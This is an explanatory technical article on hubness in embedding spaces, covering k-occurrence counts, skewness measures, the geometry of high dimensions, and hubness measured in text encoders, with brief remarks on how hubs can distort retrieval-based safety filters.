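# Hubness in embedding spaces and its effect on retrieval-based safety filters

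## Embeddings, nearest neighbours and hubs

Hubness is an imbalance in similarity search, in which a computer compares each query with a large collection of texts, images or sounds and picks the closest few items. A small number of items appear in the results for many queries, often ones to which they are irrelevant, while many other items appear rarely or never. Researchers call the frequent items hubs and the rare ones antihubs. The effect became known largely through music recommendation. It matters more widely now because search engines, chatbots that look up documents and some safety filters all work by finding the stored items nearest to an input.

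### Embeddings and distance

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, image or sound so that similar items get similar lists. Programs use embeddings because they cannot compare the meanings of two paragraphs directly. OpenAI, which sells access to embedding models, explains that the smaller the distance between two lists, the more closely related the texts are likely to be. The lists commonly contain several hundred to a few thousand numbers. An item's position relative to the others matters more than any single number, which rarely means anything by itself.

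Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and lie 1.4 apart. Doubling the second one to (8, 6) leaves the cosine at 0.96 but increases the distance to 5.4.

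The choice between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance often makes no difference in practice. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 by default, and for two embeddings *a* and *b* of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*). A higher cosine therefore always means a smaller distance, so both measures rank the collection identically. If a model's embeddings vary in length, a developer can first divide each one by its length. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) lists this conversion among several others. Hubness depends only on which items rank near the top, so both measures give the same hubs once all embeddings have length 1.

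### The index and two ways to search it

Faiss is an open-source search toolkit from Meta. A developer adds embeddings to an index, the collection to be searched, then submits a query embedding and gets back the closest stored embeddings. The simplest method measures the distance from the query to every stored embedding. This is too slow for large collections, so large systems usually use approximate search, which compresses the embeddings or searches only part of the index and sometimes misses a true neighbour.

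Douze and colleagues distinguish two operations on an index. Top-k retrieval returns the k stored items closest to the query, however far away they are. A threshold search, which they call range search, returns every item within a chosen distance ε of the query, so it may return thousands of items or none.

Top-k search and radius search can give very different results on real data. In *Vector search with small radiuses*, Szilvasy, Mazaré and Douze (2024) studied systems that must make a yes-or-no decision from search results, such as whether an image matches one in a database. They list trust and safety among the uses of similarity search. They drew 100,000 query images and 10 million database images from a public collection of Flickr photographs. At a search radius of 1, which for embeddings of length 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, 92% of the queries had no match, while a handful had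 more than 2,000. A top-10 search would have returned ten images for each query without a match, all outside the radius.

One difficulty with a threshold is that a fixed distance must indicate the same degree of similarity throughout the collection. Szilvasy and colleagues point out that neighbours can lie much closer together in some regions than in others, and they assume a model whose training has evened out these differences. A system can also fetch the k nearest neighbours and then drop any that fall outside the threshold.

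### Counting how often each item appears

The basic measure of hubness is the k-occurrence of an item x, written N_k(x), which is the number of queries whose k nearest stored items include x. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, define it within a single data set, where each point is used in turn as the query and the remaining points are the items. For a search system, it is more natural to use queries that are separate from the stored documents, as the document retrieval paper *HypRAG* (2026) does.

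A hub is an item whose k-occurrence is far above average. An antihub appears in no top-k list, or almost none. Radovanović and colleagues include items with a few appearances, while *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, uses the term only for items with a k-occurrence of zero.

As a small example of the tally, suppose a model produces embeddings of only two numbers, so that every item is a point on a plane. The index holds six items: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (0, 4), D at (−4, 0), E at (0, −4) and F at (7, 7). For each of ten queries, the system returns the two nearest items by Euclidean distance.

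| Query | Position | Two nearest items, with distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | B (1.0), A (3.0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | B (1.4), A (3.2) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | C (1.0), A (3.0) |
| 4 | (1, 3) | C (1.4), A (3.2) |
| 5 | (−1, 3) | C (1.4), A (3.2) |
| 6 | (−3, 0) | D (1.0), A (3.0) |
| 7 | (−3, 1) | D (1.4), A (3.2) |
| 8 | (0, −3) | E (1.0), A (3.0) |
| 9 | (3, 3) | B (3.2), C (3.2) |
| 10 | (−3, −3) | D (3.2), E (3.2) |

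N_2 is the number of times each item appears. The lower rows show how often each item would appear if the system instead returned everything within a fixed distance.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 (N_2) | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Within distance 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Within distance 3.5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Item A is the hub. It sits in the middle, so it is the second-closest item to almost every query and appears for eight of the ten, although it is not the closest to any of them. With k = 1 it would never appear, so a k-occurrence means little without the value of k. Item F, which sits in a corner, is an antihub.

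The N_2 row must add up to 20, because each query fills exactly k places and Q queries therefore fill kQ. With m items in the index, the average count is kQ/m, which here is 20/6, or about 3.3. The embedding model and the distance measure affect only how the items share the total. Since A takes eight of the 20 places, the other five items have twelve between them, an average of 2.4 each. If A were deleted, its eight places would pass to other items and the total would stay the same.

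The same arithmetic gives a minimum for the number of items that are never retrieved. *HypRAG* reports a test with 100,000 passages, 6,980 queries and k = 10. Those queries fill 69,800 result places, so at least 30,200 passages would have stayed unretrieved even if no passage had appeared twice. A large share of unretrieved items is therefore evidence of hubness only when there are enough queries for every item to be retrieved.

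A threshold search does not return a fixed number of results, and a strict threshold removes A from them altogether. Radovanović and colleagues state that hubness does not occur in graphs that link every pair of points closer than a fixed distance. The example suggests caution in applying this to a working system, because a threshold of 3.5 returns exactly the same lists as the top-2 search, including the hub. A threshold helps when it is strict enough to exclude an item that is moderately close to everything.

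### Measuring the imbalance

To describe a whole index with one number, researchers usually take the skewness of its k-occurrences:

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ is the mean of the counts, σ is their standard deviation and E is the average over all items. Cubing the deviations keeps their sign and gives the largest ones most of the weight. A symmetrical spread of counts scores 0, and a few very high counts alongside many low ones raise the score. The six N_2 values above give a score of 0.73. On real data with k = 10, Radovanović and colleagues measured 0.126 for a small dataset of iris flower measurements and 1.916 for Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails that people had labelled as spam or not.

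Chance alone produces some unevenness, so a raw count needs a baseline. If each of the ten queries had picked its two items at random, a given item would still have appeared eight or more times in about one in 300 trials. *GICDM* states that for k = 5, without hubness, the most frequent 1% of items should appear slightly more than twice as often as the average item, and fewer than 1% of items should never appear. Comparing results with reference values like these is safer than looking for a natural cut-off between hubs and ordinary items, since counts tend to rise gradually from ordinary items to hubs.

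### Where hubs were first noticed

The word "hub" in this sense comes from music research. Aucouturier and Pachet (2004), in *Improving Timbre Similarity*, built a system that matched songs by their overall sound and tested it on 350 titles. For a Jimi Hendrix rock song, it returned other Hendrix tracks, Gary Moore and The Clash, which was reasonable, but it ranked a calm folk song by Joni Mitchell fifth. The Mitchell song was in the top ten for 57 of the 350 titles, while the average song was in the top ten for 10. The problem persisted in a larger collection. When Aucouturier and Pachet (2008), in *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives*, used 15,460 songs and lists of 100, the same track appeared in 3,255 lists, and a song by the French band Noir Désir appeared in 4,090, more than a quarter of all the lists.

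Aucouturier and Pachet defined hubs more narrowly than the definition that later became standard. They required a hub to appear often and also be a wrong answer most of the time. A Beatles song might be close to much of the pop in a collection because it sounds like 1960s pop, and they did not want to count that as an error. Later work defines hubs by the number of appearances alone and treats errors separately, as bad k-occurrences. A bad k-occurrence is an appearance of an item in the top-k list of a query whose true label differs from the item's label.

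They also found that whether a song is a hub depends on how its sound is modelled. In lists of each song's 20 nearest neighbours, "Fly" by Sugar Ray appeared 75 times under one model and 23 times, close to the average, under another. A song by Francis Cabrel rose from 29 appearances under the first model to 122 under the second. A list of hubs is therefore specific to one collection and one model, and replacing the embedding model can change it.

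Speech researchers had found a similar problem earlier. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) examined a system that decides whether a recording matches a claimed speaker. They used "lambs" for speakers whose stored voice models accept impostors unusually often, and "wolves" for speakers who are unusually often accepted as someone else. Using almost 400,000 scores between recordings and the models of other speakers, they rejected the hypothesis that speakers do not differ in these respects. A lamb closely resembles a hub in an index. The system accepted or refused speakers by a fixed threshold, which is another reason not to assume that thresholds solve the problem.

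*The Myth of Goats* (Hicklin, Watson and Ulery, 2005) bears on hubs only by analogy, although papers on hubness often cite it as early evidence. This fingerprint study measured only "goats", people whose prints are hard to match with their own earlier prints, and found that less than 0.05% of 6,000 travellers had fingers that were usually hard to match. It did not measure whether some prints match too many other people's, as hubs would.

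These reports did not establish whether particular algorithms caused hubs. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović gave the first general account in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data* (2009) and extended it in a 2010 paper. They examined 50 real data sets, including text and gene measurements, as well as simulated points, and traced hubs to how distances behave in high-dimensional data.

A filter that judges an input by its nearest stored examples is exposed to the same imbalance, as is an AI agent that acts on the stored notes nearest to its current task. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, warn that hubs may spread their labels too widely while the information in antihubs is lost. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes hubs bringing irrelevant context into retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language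 model answers using retrieved documents. This suggests that, in a safety filter, one harmful example in a central position could cause false alarms on many innocent inputs, while another, stored to catch a real threat, might never be retrieved.

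## Why high-dimensional data produces hubs

In the six-item example, A became a hub because it lay in the middle and no query had two other items close by. If thousands of items were scattered over the same plane, A would lose its advantage, because nearly every query would have many closer items. High-dimensional data is almost never that dense. Even among 10,000 items, a query's nearest neighbours can be almost as far away as everything else, which gives an item near the middle an unusually good chance of appearing in the query's list of nearest neighbours.

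### Distances become similar

Suppose that each coordinate of a point is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With d coordinates, the squared distance from the centre is a sum of d random terms that average 1 each, so it is near d and the distance is near √d. Adding coordinates moves the points outwards but barely changes the spread of their distances, whose standard deviation levels off at about 0.71. In 100 dimensions, about 95% of the points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre, so they form a thin shell with almost no points near the middle.

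Distances between pairs of points follow the same pattern. Two such points lie about √(2d) apart, with a standard deviation close to 1 however large d is. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* gives a general formula for the spread as a fraction of the average distance:

spread / average ≈ σ / (2μ√d)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference between two points in a single coordinate. For normal data the right-hand side equals 0.71/√d, which is 41% in three dimensions and 4% in 300. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this drop with 10,000 distances between normal points. In 300 dimensions most distances are around 25 and none is below 20. Researchers call this effect distance concentration.

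Cosine similarity concentrates too. If the data is centred on zero, the cosine between two random points averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

Concentration of distances makes a ranking fragile because a little noise can change which item is nearest, but it does not explain why the same item would be nearest to many different queries. That happens only if the small remaining differences in distance consistently favour the same items.

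### Why a central position helps

They do favour the same items, because an item near the centroid is closer than average to everything. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*, give a short proof that works for any distribution of data. It rests on the following identity, in which c is the centroid of the queries q and E is the average over them:

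E‖x − q‖² = ‖x − c‖² + E‖q − c‖²

An item x's average squared distance to the queries equals its squared distance from their centroid c plus the queries' own average squared distance from c. This follows from writing x − q as (x − c) − (q − c) for each query q and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero because c is the mean of the queries. The last term is the same for every item, so items closer to the centroid have a smaller average squared distance to the queries, a tendency known as spatial centrality.

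If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between an item x and the queries equals x · c, where c is the queries' centroid. Items that point closer to the direction of c therefore have a higher average cosine with the queries. If c is zero, every item has the same average cosine.

Both formulas use the centroid of the queries, which need not resemble the stored items. Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data* (2018) describes how product recommendations can repeat the same few products when a shopper's history comes from one retailer's cluster and the recommendations must come from another's. The post calls this cross-cluster hubness and treats it as independent of dimension. In a safety filter, user messages and stored harmful examples could easily form separate clusters, though this is an inference from shopping data.

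The identity holds in any number of dimensions, so spatial centrality alone cannot explain hubs. The number of dimensions matters because it determines how far away the nearest neighbours are compared with the average point. Near the centre of 10,000 normally distributed points in three dimensions, a point's fifth-nearest neighbour is only about 0.12 away, while the average distance between points is 2.3. Only queries very close to a central point return it, and those queries have many other points just as near. In 100 dimensions, the fifth-nearest neighbour of a typical point is about 11.3 away, and the average distance is 14.1. A point that is slightly closer to the others on average is therefore returned for many more queries.

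### A worked example in 100 dimensions

Take 10,000 normal points in 100 dimensions, use each in turn as a query, and compare two of them. Point b lies at the average distance from the mean, 9.98. Point a lies two standard deviations closer, at 8.56, and about 200 of the 10,000 points are at least as central. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the typical distances to a random point:

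from b: √(100 + 9.98²) ≈ 14.1

from a: √(100 + 8.56²) ≈ 13.2

The difference is only 7%, but its effect on the top-5 lists is much larger. Consider a query that also lies 9.98 from the mean, with its fifth-nearest neighbour at 11.3. A point at distance r from the mean gets into the list if the angle θ between it and the query, measured at the mean, is small enough. By the law of cosines, the condition is:

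cos θ > (9.98² + r² − 11.3²) / (2 × 9.98 × r)

The right-hand side is 0.36 for b and 0.26 for a. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1, so b needs a cosine 3.6 standard deviations above average, while a needs one only 2.6 above. Under the exact distribution of these cosines, b would appear in about 1.2 lists and a in about 39, roughly thirty times as many.

| Position of the point | Distance from the mean | Cosine needed | Expected top-5 lists out of 10,000 |
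|---|---|---|---|
| At the average distance | 9.98 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| One standard deviation closer | 9.27 | 0.31 | 8 |
| Two standard deviations closer | 8.56 | 0.26 | 39 |
| Three standard deviations closer | 7.86 | 0.21 | 160 |

This estimate approximates every query as lying at the typical distance from the mean. Averaged over all positions, it gives a count of 5.2, close to the required average of 5. A point at the average distance appears in far fewer than five nearest-neighbor lists because points closer to the mean fill those lists instead.

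Each step towards the centre multiplies the count by about four to seven, so a modest, roughly symmetrical spread of positions becomes a very lopsided spread of counts. *GICDM* points out that deleting the most central points would not fix this, because the next most central points would then become the hubs.

### The theorem on central points

Radovanović and colleagues turned part of this reasoning into a theorem about normal data. They compare two points that keep the same relative positions as the number of dimensions grows. Let μ(d) and σ(d) be the mean and standard deviation of the distance from the centre in d dimensions. Place the points at these distances from the centre:

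λ₁ = μ(d) + c₁σ(d) and λ₂ = μ(d) + c₂σ(d), with c₁ < c₂ ≤ 0

Neither point is farther out than average, and the point at λ₁ is the more central. In the worked example, c₁ is −2 and c₂ is 0. Let M(d, λ) be the average distance from a point at distance λ to a random data point, and let Δ(d) be the gap between the two averages:

Δ(d) = M(d, λ₂) − M(d, λ₁)

Their Theorem 1 states that there is some dimension d₀ such that, for every d > d₀,

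Δ(d) > 0 and Δ(d + 2) > Δ(d)

The theorem means that the more central point is closer to the data on average, and that this difference in distance grows with every two dimensions added. They add that d₀ is often 0 in practice. Because the theorem concerns the distribution and not a particular sample, the difference is not caused by having too few points.

The growth has a ceiling. Expanding the averages for large d gives approximately

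Δ(d) ≈ (c₂ − c₁)/2 − (c₁² − c₂²) / (8√(2d))

For the two points in the example, the gap is 0.59 in three dimensions by exact calculation and 0.96 in 100, and it never exceeds 1. From three dimensions upwards, the distances from either point to the rest of the data have a standard deviation of between about 0.7 and 0.9, so the change the theorem describes is real but fairly modest. Three-dimensional data already has more than half of the gap found in 100 dimensions, yet it shows no hubs because its nearest neighbours are so close. Explaining hubs therefore also requires knowing how near a point must be to enter a nearest-neighbour list.

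Radovanović and colleagues did not formally link the theorem to the skewness of k-occurrences, and left this for later work. *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces* (Angiulli, 2018) provides much of this link by deriving a formula for the number of k-occurrences of a given point when the number of dimensions is high but finite.

### What happens in simulations

Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points, found each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and counted how often each point appeared among the neighbours of others. They used normally distributed data and uniform data, in which each coordinate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The table gives the skewness of the counts and the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean.

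| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform | Skewness, normal | Correlation, uniform | Correlation, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 | −0.018 | −0.053 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 | −0.803 | −0.877 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 | −0.865 | −0.874 |

In three dimensions, the number of nearest-neighbour lists a point appears in looks random and has almost no relation to the point's position. By 20 dimensions, the points near the centre are clearly the ones that appear most often. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions hardly changes the correlation between position and count but greatly increases the skewness of the counts, so central points still appear most often, but by a much larger margin. In 100 dimensions, the most frequent points drawn from a normal distribution appeared in several hundred lists, against an average of five.

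Radovanović and colleagues also tried several measures other than Euclidean distance, including some that others had proposed specifically for high-dimensional data. They found skewed counts in virtually every combination of measure and data distribution, so the choice of Euclidean distance was not responsible. The exception was cosine similarity on normally distributed data.

Later simulations also found that hubness increases with dimension. *Mitigating dimensionality effects with robust graph constructions for testing* (2023), a statistics paper on comparing two samples, tracked the counts from 5 to 500 dimensions. The average count stayed about the same for randomly chosen points but rose steeply for the five points with the highest counts. The paper found the same lopsided pattern when the data came from two slightly different distributions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval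 Instability in Embedding Spaces* found the same increase in hubness up to 10,000 dimensions, though it used only 500 points.

However, skewness scores from different simulations are hard to compare. Hara and colleagues measured a skewness of 2.83 for 1,000 normally distributed points in 1,000 dimensions with k = 10, far below the 19.210 in the table. Their lists held the nearest 1% of the data instead of the nearest 0.05%. A point needs a less exceptional alignment to enter a list that covers a larger share of the data, so a central position multiplies its chances by less. The lower score therefore does not mean that 1,000 dimensions are safer than 100.

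### The condition for hubs in the limit

An older theorem identifies which kinds of data produce hubs and which do not. Newman and Rinott proved it in 1985, and Radovanović and colleagues restate it. It assumes that the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and that the distance between two points is a sum of contributions g, one from each coordinate. For squared Euclidean distance, the contribution of a coordinate with values X and Y is g(X, Y) = (X − Y)². The condition depends on one correlation, in which X, Y and Z are independent values of the same coordinate:

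β = Corr(g(X, Y), g(X, Z))

If β is positive, a value of X close to one random value tends to be close to another as well, so some values are closer to random values on average than others are. With β = 0, no value has this advantage.

Let N₁ be the number of points that have a given point as their single nearest neighbour. The theorem first lets the number of dimensions go to infinity, and then the number of points:

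- If β = 0, N₁ follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and its variance tends to 1.
- If β > 0, N₁ tends to 0 in distribution, and its variance tends to infinity.

A Poisson distribution with mean 1 represents ordinary chance variation, in which about 2% of points appear four times or more. The counts must still average about 1 when β > 0, so the result for that case can hold only if nearly all points have a count of zero and a vanishing share of points, the hubs, have very large counts.

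For squared Euclidean distance, β is easy to work out. If m is the mean of the coordinate, then

β = Var((X − m)²) / Var((X − Y)²)

This gives 1/4 for normal data and 1/7 for uniform data. The order matches the table, where normal data has higher skewness in 20 and 100 dimensions, although the theorem does not rank finite data sets. β is zero only if every possible value lies equally far from the mean, as with a coordinate that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Points made of such coordinates are all the same distance from the centre, so none is more central than another.

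The order of the two limits matters. If the number of points goes to infinity before the number of dimensions does, the counts follow the Poisson distribution in all the cases studied and there are no hubs, as in the crowded plane at the start of the section. In principle, then, enough data removes hubs in any fixed number of dimensions, but the amount needed in high dimensions is unattainable. A normal cloud in 100 dimensions would need more than 10⁸⁰ points before its centre had five neighbours within a distance of 1.

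Researchers in the 1980s knew that the theorem predicted hubs but gave the prediction little weight, partly because simulations approached the limit slowly. They were also more interested in people's similarity judgements than in lists of numbers. The simulations with 10,000 points show that strong hubness appears long before the limit.

Geometry alone prevents hubs only in very low dimensions. In Euclidean space, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most 2 others on a line, 5 on a plane and 11 in three dimensions. This maximum grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A high maximum allows hubs but does not guarantee them, so the distribution of the data also matters.

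### Real data and intrinsic dimensionality

Real data breaks the assumptions behind both theorems because its features depend on one another and its points form clusters. Embeddings may contain 1,000 numbers each but vary in only a few dozen independent ways. The number of independent ways in which data varies is its intrinsic dimensionality.

In 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness of the k-occurrences, with k = 10, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimensionality. The table below uses five of these data sets to show how much the two measures of dimensionality can differ. "Shuffled" gives the skewness after an experiment described below the table.

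| Data set | Points | Features | Intrinsic dimensionality | Skewness | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.126 | −0.068 |
| Handwritten digits (mfeat-factors) | 2,000 | 216 | 8.5 | 0.826 | 5.493 |
| Spambase emails | 4,601 | 57 | 11.5 | 1.916 | 2.292 |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 11,885 | 55.0 | 8.796 | 7.247 |
| Newsgroup posts | 1,999 | 7,827 | 3,226.4 | 1.980 | 1.765 |

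Radovanović and colleagues tested whether intrinsic dimensionality has an effect of its own by shuffling each feature's values separately among the points. This preserved each feature's distribution but removed the links between features, which raised the intrinsic dimensionality to the full number of features. Skewness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional data sets. For the handwritten digits, it rose from 0.826 to 5.493, although the number of features stayed the same.

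The relationship has many exceptions. The newsgroup posts have by far the highest intrinsic dimensionality in the table, yet their skewness is close to that of Spambase. The film reviews have more than four times the skewness of the newsgroup posts, and shuffling slightly reduced the skewness of both. An intrinsic dimensionality estimate is therefore a poor substitute for counting k-occurrences in the index.

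A related test used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data varies most and discards the rest. On real data, the skewness stayed roughly constant as the method removed features, then dropped suddenly when only a small percentage remained. Radovanović and colleagues place the drop at the intrinsic dimensionality, below which removing more features loses real information. By the same reasoning, shortening the embeddings in a search system would probably not remove hubs until it also made the search results worse.

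Hubs in real data are usually central members of a cluster. They may be far from the global mean, because the mean of a collection with many topics can be far from all of them. Radovanović and colleagues grouped each data set with k-means, an algorithm that assigns points to the nearest of several centres, and correlated the points' k-occurrences with their distance to the closest centre. In most data sets, this correlation was considerably stronger than the one with distance from the global mean. For the handwritten digits, it was −0.688, compared with −0.113 for the global mean. A collection with many clusters can therefore have hubs in each.

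The size of this difference may be overstated, because Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters for each data set by searching for the value that gave the strongest correlation, which favours the cluster centres in the comparison. But they confirmed the pattern by inspecting individual plots, and it also appears in artificial data made by mixing several distributions, where hubs tend to lie near the mean of each distribution.

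### When hubs do not appear

High-dimensional data does not produce hubs if it has no centre. *GICDM* compared 20,000 points from a normal distribution in 32 dimensions with 20,000 points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in the same space. The normal data had hubs near its mean, but there were none on the sphere, where every position is equivalent.

This also explains the exception in the simulations. Cosine similarity compares only directions, and the directions of centred normal data are spread evenly over a sphere. But uniform data between 0 and 1 has only positive coordinates, so its points share a general direction, and those closest to that direction become hubs under cosine similarity too.

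Scaling embeddings to length 1 puts them on a sphere but does not spread them evenly over it. *GICDM* found that projecting data onto a sphere generally leaves hubs in place unless the data was normally distributed. The embeddings of many neural networks point in similar directions, a tendency known as anisotropy, so they have a centre even after scaling.

An infinite, evenly scattered cloud of points has no centre either, and mathematicians had proved that its neighbour counts follow a Poisson distribution. When Radovanović and colleagues simulated such a cloud with boundaries, hubs appeared. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020) likewise notes that high-dimensional data without boundaries need not have hubs, but that such data is rare in practice.

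Hubs can also arise for reasons largely unrelated to concentration. Nielsen and colleagues studied how language models choose the next token, a word or part of a word. They treated each passage as a query and every token in the model's vocabulary as an item, with more probable tokens counting as nearer. They proved that these distances do not concentrate as long as the model's predictions stay away from assigning every token the same probability. Yet with k = 10, the skewness exceeded 40 for all five models on all three text collections. The hubs were common tokens such as "the" and "and", which are good guesses in many places. On one collection, the Pythia model was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% otherwise. High skewness alone therefore does not show that an item's appearances are mistakes.

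### Is dimension or density the cause?

Low and colleagues challenged the usual explanation in their 2013 paper "The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?". They argued that the fundamental cause is the density gradient, the way data becomes denser in some directions and sparser in others. As *GICDM* explains the argument, a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side because there are more candidates there. Following these links from point to point leads towards the densest region, so points there accumulate appearances in other points' neighbour lists.

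Boundaries have the same effect even if the data is uniform inside them. A point near the edge of a filled square has neighbours only towards the interior. *GICDM* shows this with 5,000 points in a square and lists of 200 neighbours. Even in two dimensions, some points appear in visibly more lists than others. In high dimensions almost every point lies close to some boundary, so the effect reaches nearly all the data. On this view, high dimension worsens hubness but is not its original cause.

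In their reply, Hara and colleagues, who include Radovanović, accept the density gradient as a cause of hubness but conclude that high dimensionality is also required. Normally distributed data on a line has a clear density gradient, and nearest-neighbour links tend to point towards the middle. However, no point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of more than two others, so these links cannot produce hubs. That limit rises exponentially with dimension, which allows links to concentrate on a few points.

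This reading seems to fit the evidence better. High dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs, as the evenly covered sphere shows, and neither is a gradient alone, as the line shows. Radovanović and colleagues had already allowed for the sphere, since the β = 0 condition covers data in which no position is special. The square with lists of 200 suggests, however, that low dimension offers less protection against hubs when the lists are long relative to the collection.

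In high dimensions, a hub can be close to the peak of the probability density and still have few points around it. For normal data, the density per unit of volume is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that hardly any points fall in it. Radovanović and colleagues can therefore place hubs in sparse regions without contradicting the density argument, which implies that hubs lie towards dense ones.

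Hara and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly on their 1,000 normal points. They took the squared distance between each item and query and subtracted both points' squared distances from the centroid. This removes the average advantage of central items and, for normal data, also flattens the density gradient. The skewness fell from 2.83 to 0.38. Because the adjustment does both, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but it shows that the central points' advantage produced most of the hubness in that data.

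## How strong hubness is in current embedding models

Researchers have found hubs in neural encoders for text, images and sound. The strength of the hubness ranges from a mild imbalance to a case in which a text model never returned 97% of its passages.

Skewness alone is a poor way to compare these results because a few extreme counts dominate it. With 100,000 passages and ten results per query, a system that returned the same ten passages for every query would have a skewness of 100. *HypRAG* measured a higher skewness, 141.4, for a model with poor but clearly better coverage, which returned about 2,550 different passages.

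### Measures beyond skewness

Four other measures are common. The table applies them to the six-item example, where the counts were 8, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 0.

| Measure | Meaning | Value for the six items | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share never retrieved | Items with a count of zero, as a share of all items | 17% | All differences among the items that do appear |
| Share taken by the top 1% | Result places that the most frequent 1% of items fill | 40% (top item only) | Antihubs, and whether one item dominates within the 1% |
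| Robin Hood index | Share of result places that would have to move to make all counts equal | 0.27 | Whether the excess belongs to one huge hub or many small ones |
| Gini coefficient | Average difference between two counts, divided by twice the mean | 0.38 | Whether the inequality comes from hubs or antihubs |

With m items, Q queries and a mean count of μ = kQ/m, the Robin Hood index is

H = Σ |N_k(x) − μ| / (2kQ)

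The sum over all items counts every misplaced appearance twice, once as a surplus and once as a shortage, so the formula halves it.

The Robin Hood index and skewness can move in opposite directions. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) applied a score correction to the embeddings from one of the sentence-embedding models they studied. The Robin Hood index fell from 0.35 to 0.20, while skewness rose from 8.79 to 20.98. Most counts had become more even, but a few very large hubs remained.

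Equal counts are the ideal under all of these measures, which is questionable. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) point out in *T-Retrievability* that some documents are relevant to more queries than others, so an accurate search system should return them more often. A good system can therefore have a high Gini coefficient.

### Text encoders

Nielsen and Hansen tested four pretrained Sentence-BERT models on three collections, using each text as a query and retrieving the ten nearest texts. Skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a set of old discussion posts, but only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. The same model can thus have severe hubness on one collection and little on another. Nielsen and Hansen suggest that hubness was lower on Yahoo Answers because it was in all four models' training data, and they attribute the low values on news to the collection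 itself.

Some of the newsgroup hubs were bad data. The collection contained 268 texts that were empty or held only spaces. Ten of them appeared in more than 100 lists each, while 252 appeared in none. Each list also has ten entries, which suggests that these texts had identical embeddings and that the search broke ties the same way every time. If so, some copies of a text can become hubs while others become antihubs.

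*HypRAG* reports the most extreme figures for text. It used 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real search queries, to compare methods of pooling, which combines a model's token embeddings into one embedding for the passage. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline in which each query picks ten passages at random.

| Model and pooling method | Skewness | Never retrieved | Average count of the retrieved passages |
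|---|---|---|---|
| HyTE-FH, classification token | 141.4 | 97.45% | 27.4 |
| EucBERT, average of all tokens | 71.3 | 74.30% | 2.7 |
| HyTE-FH, outward-weighted midpoint | 17.0 | 61.60% | 1.8 |
| Random retrieval | 1.2 | 50% | 1.4 |

HyTE-FH is a model that uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. EucBERT is its conventional counterpart, with the same size and training. The classification token is a token whose embedding represents the whole passage. The outward-weighted midpoint is an average that gives more weight to tokens far from the centre.

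With only 6,980 queries, half the passages would go unretrieved by chance, so the 61.60% unretrieved in the table is much weaker evidence of hubness than it looks. But the skewness of 17.0 in the same row is far above the 1.2 expected by chance, so even the best of the three models has pronounced hubs.

*HypRAG* also describes an established model, GTE, failing on questions about a television manual. When asked about the guide to a voice assistant, GTE returned generic passages on picture quality and antenna connections. According to the paper, it returned the same generic documents for every query. That claim is hard to reconcile with GTE's respectable average answer relevance score of 0.686 out of 1 on the same manual, so the example looks more like an anecdote than a measurement of GTE's hubness.

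*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) covers the models that developers now use most. It compares 27 text embedding models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family, on 11 document collections, using result lists of 100. Models built on decoders, the architecture behind chatbots, spread their results across documents more unequally than the other models did on every collection except ArguAna, a set of arguments. This suggests that the move to larger embedding models has not solved hubness and may have made it worse.

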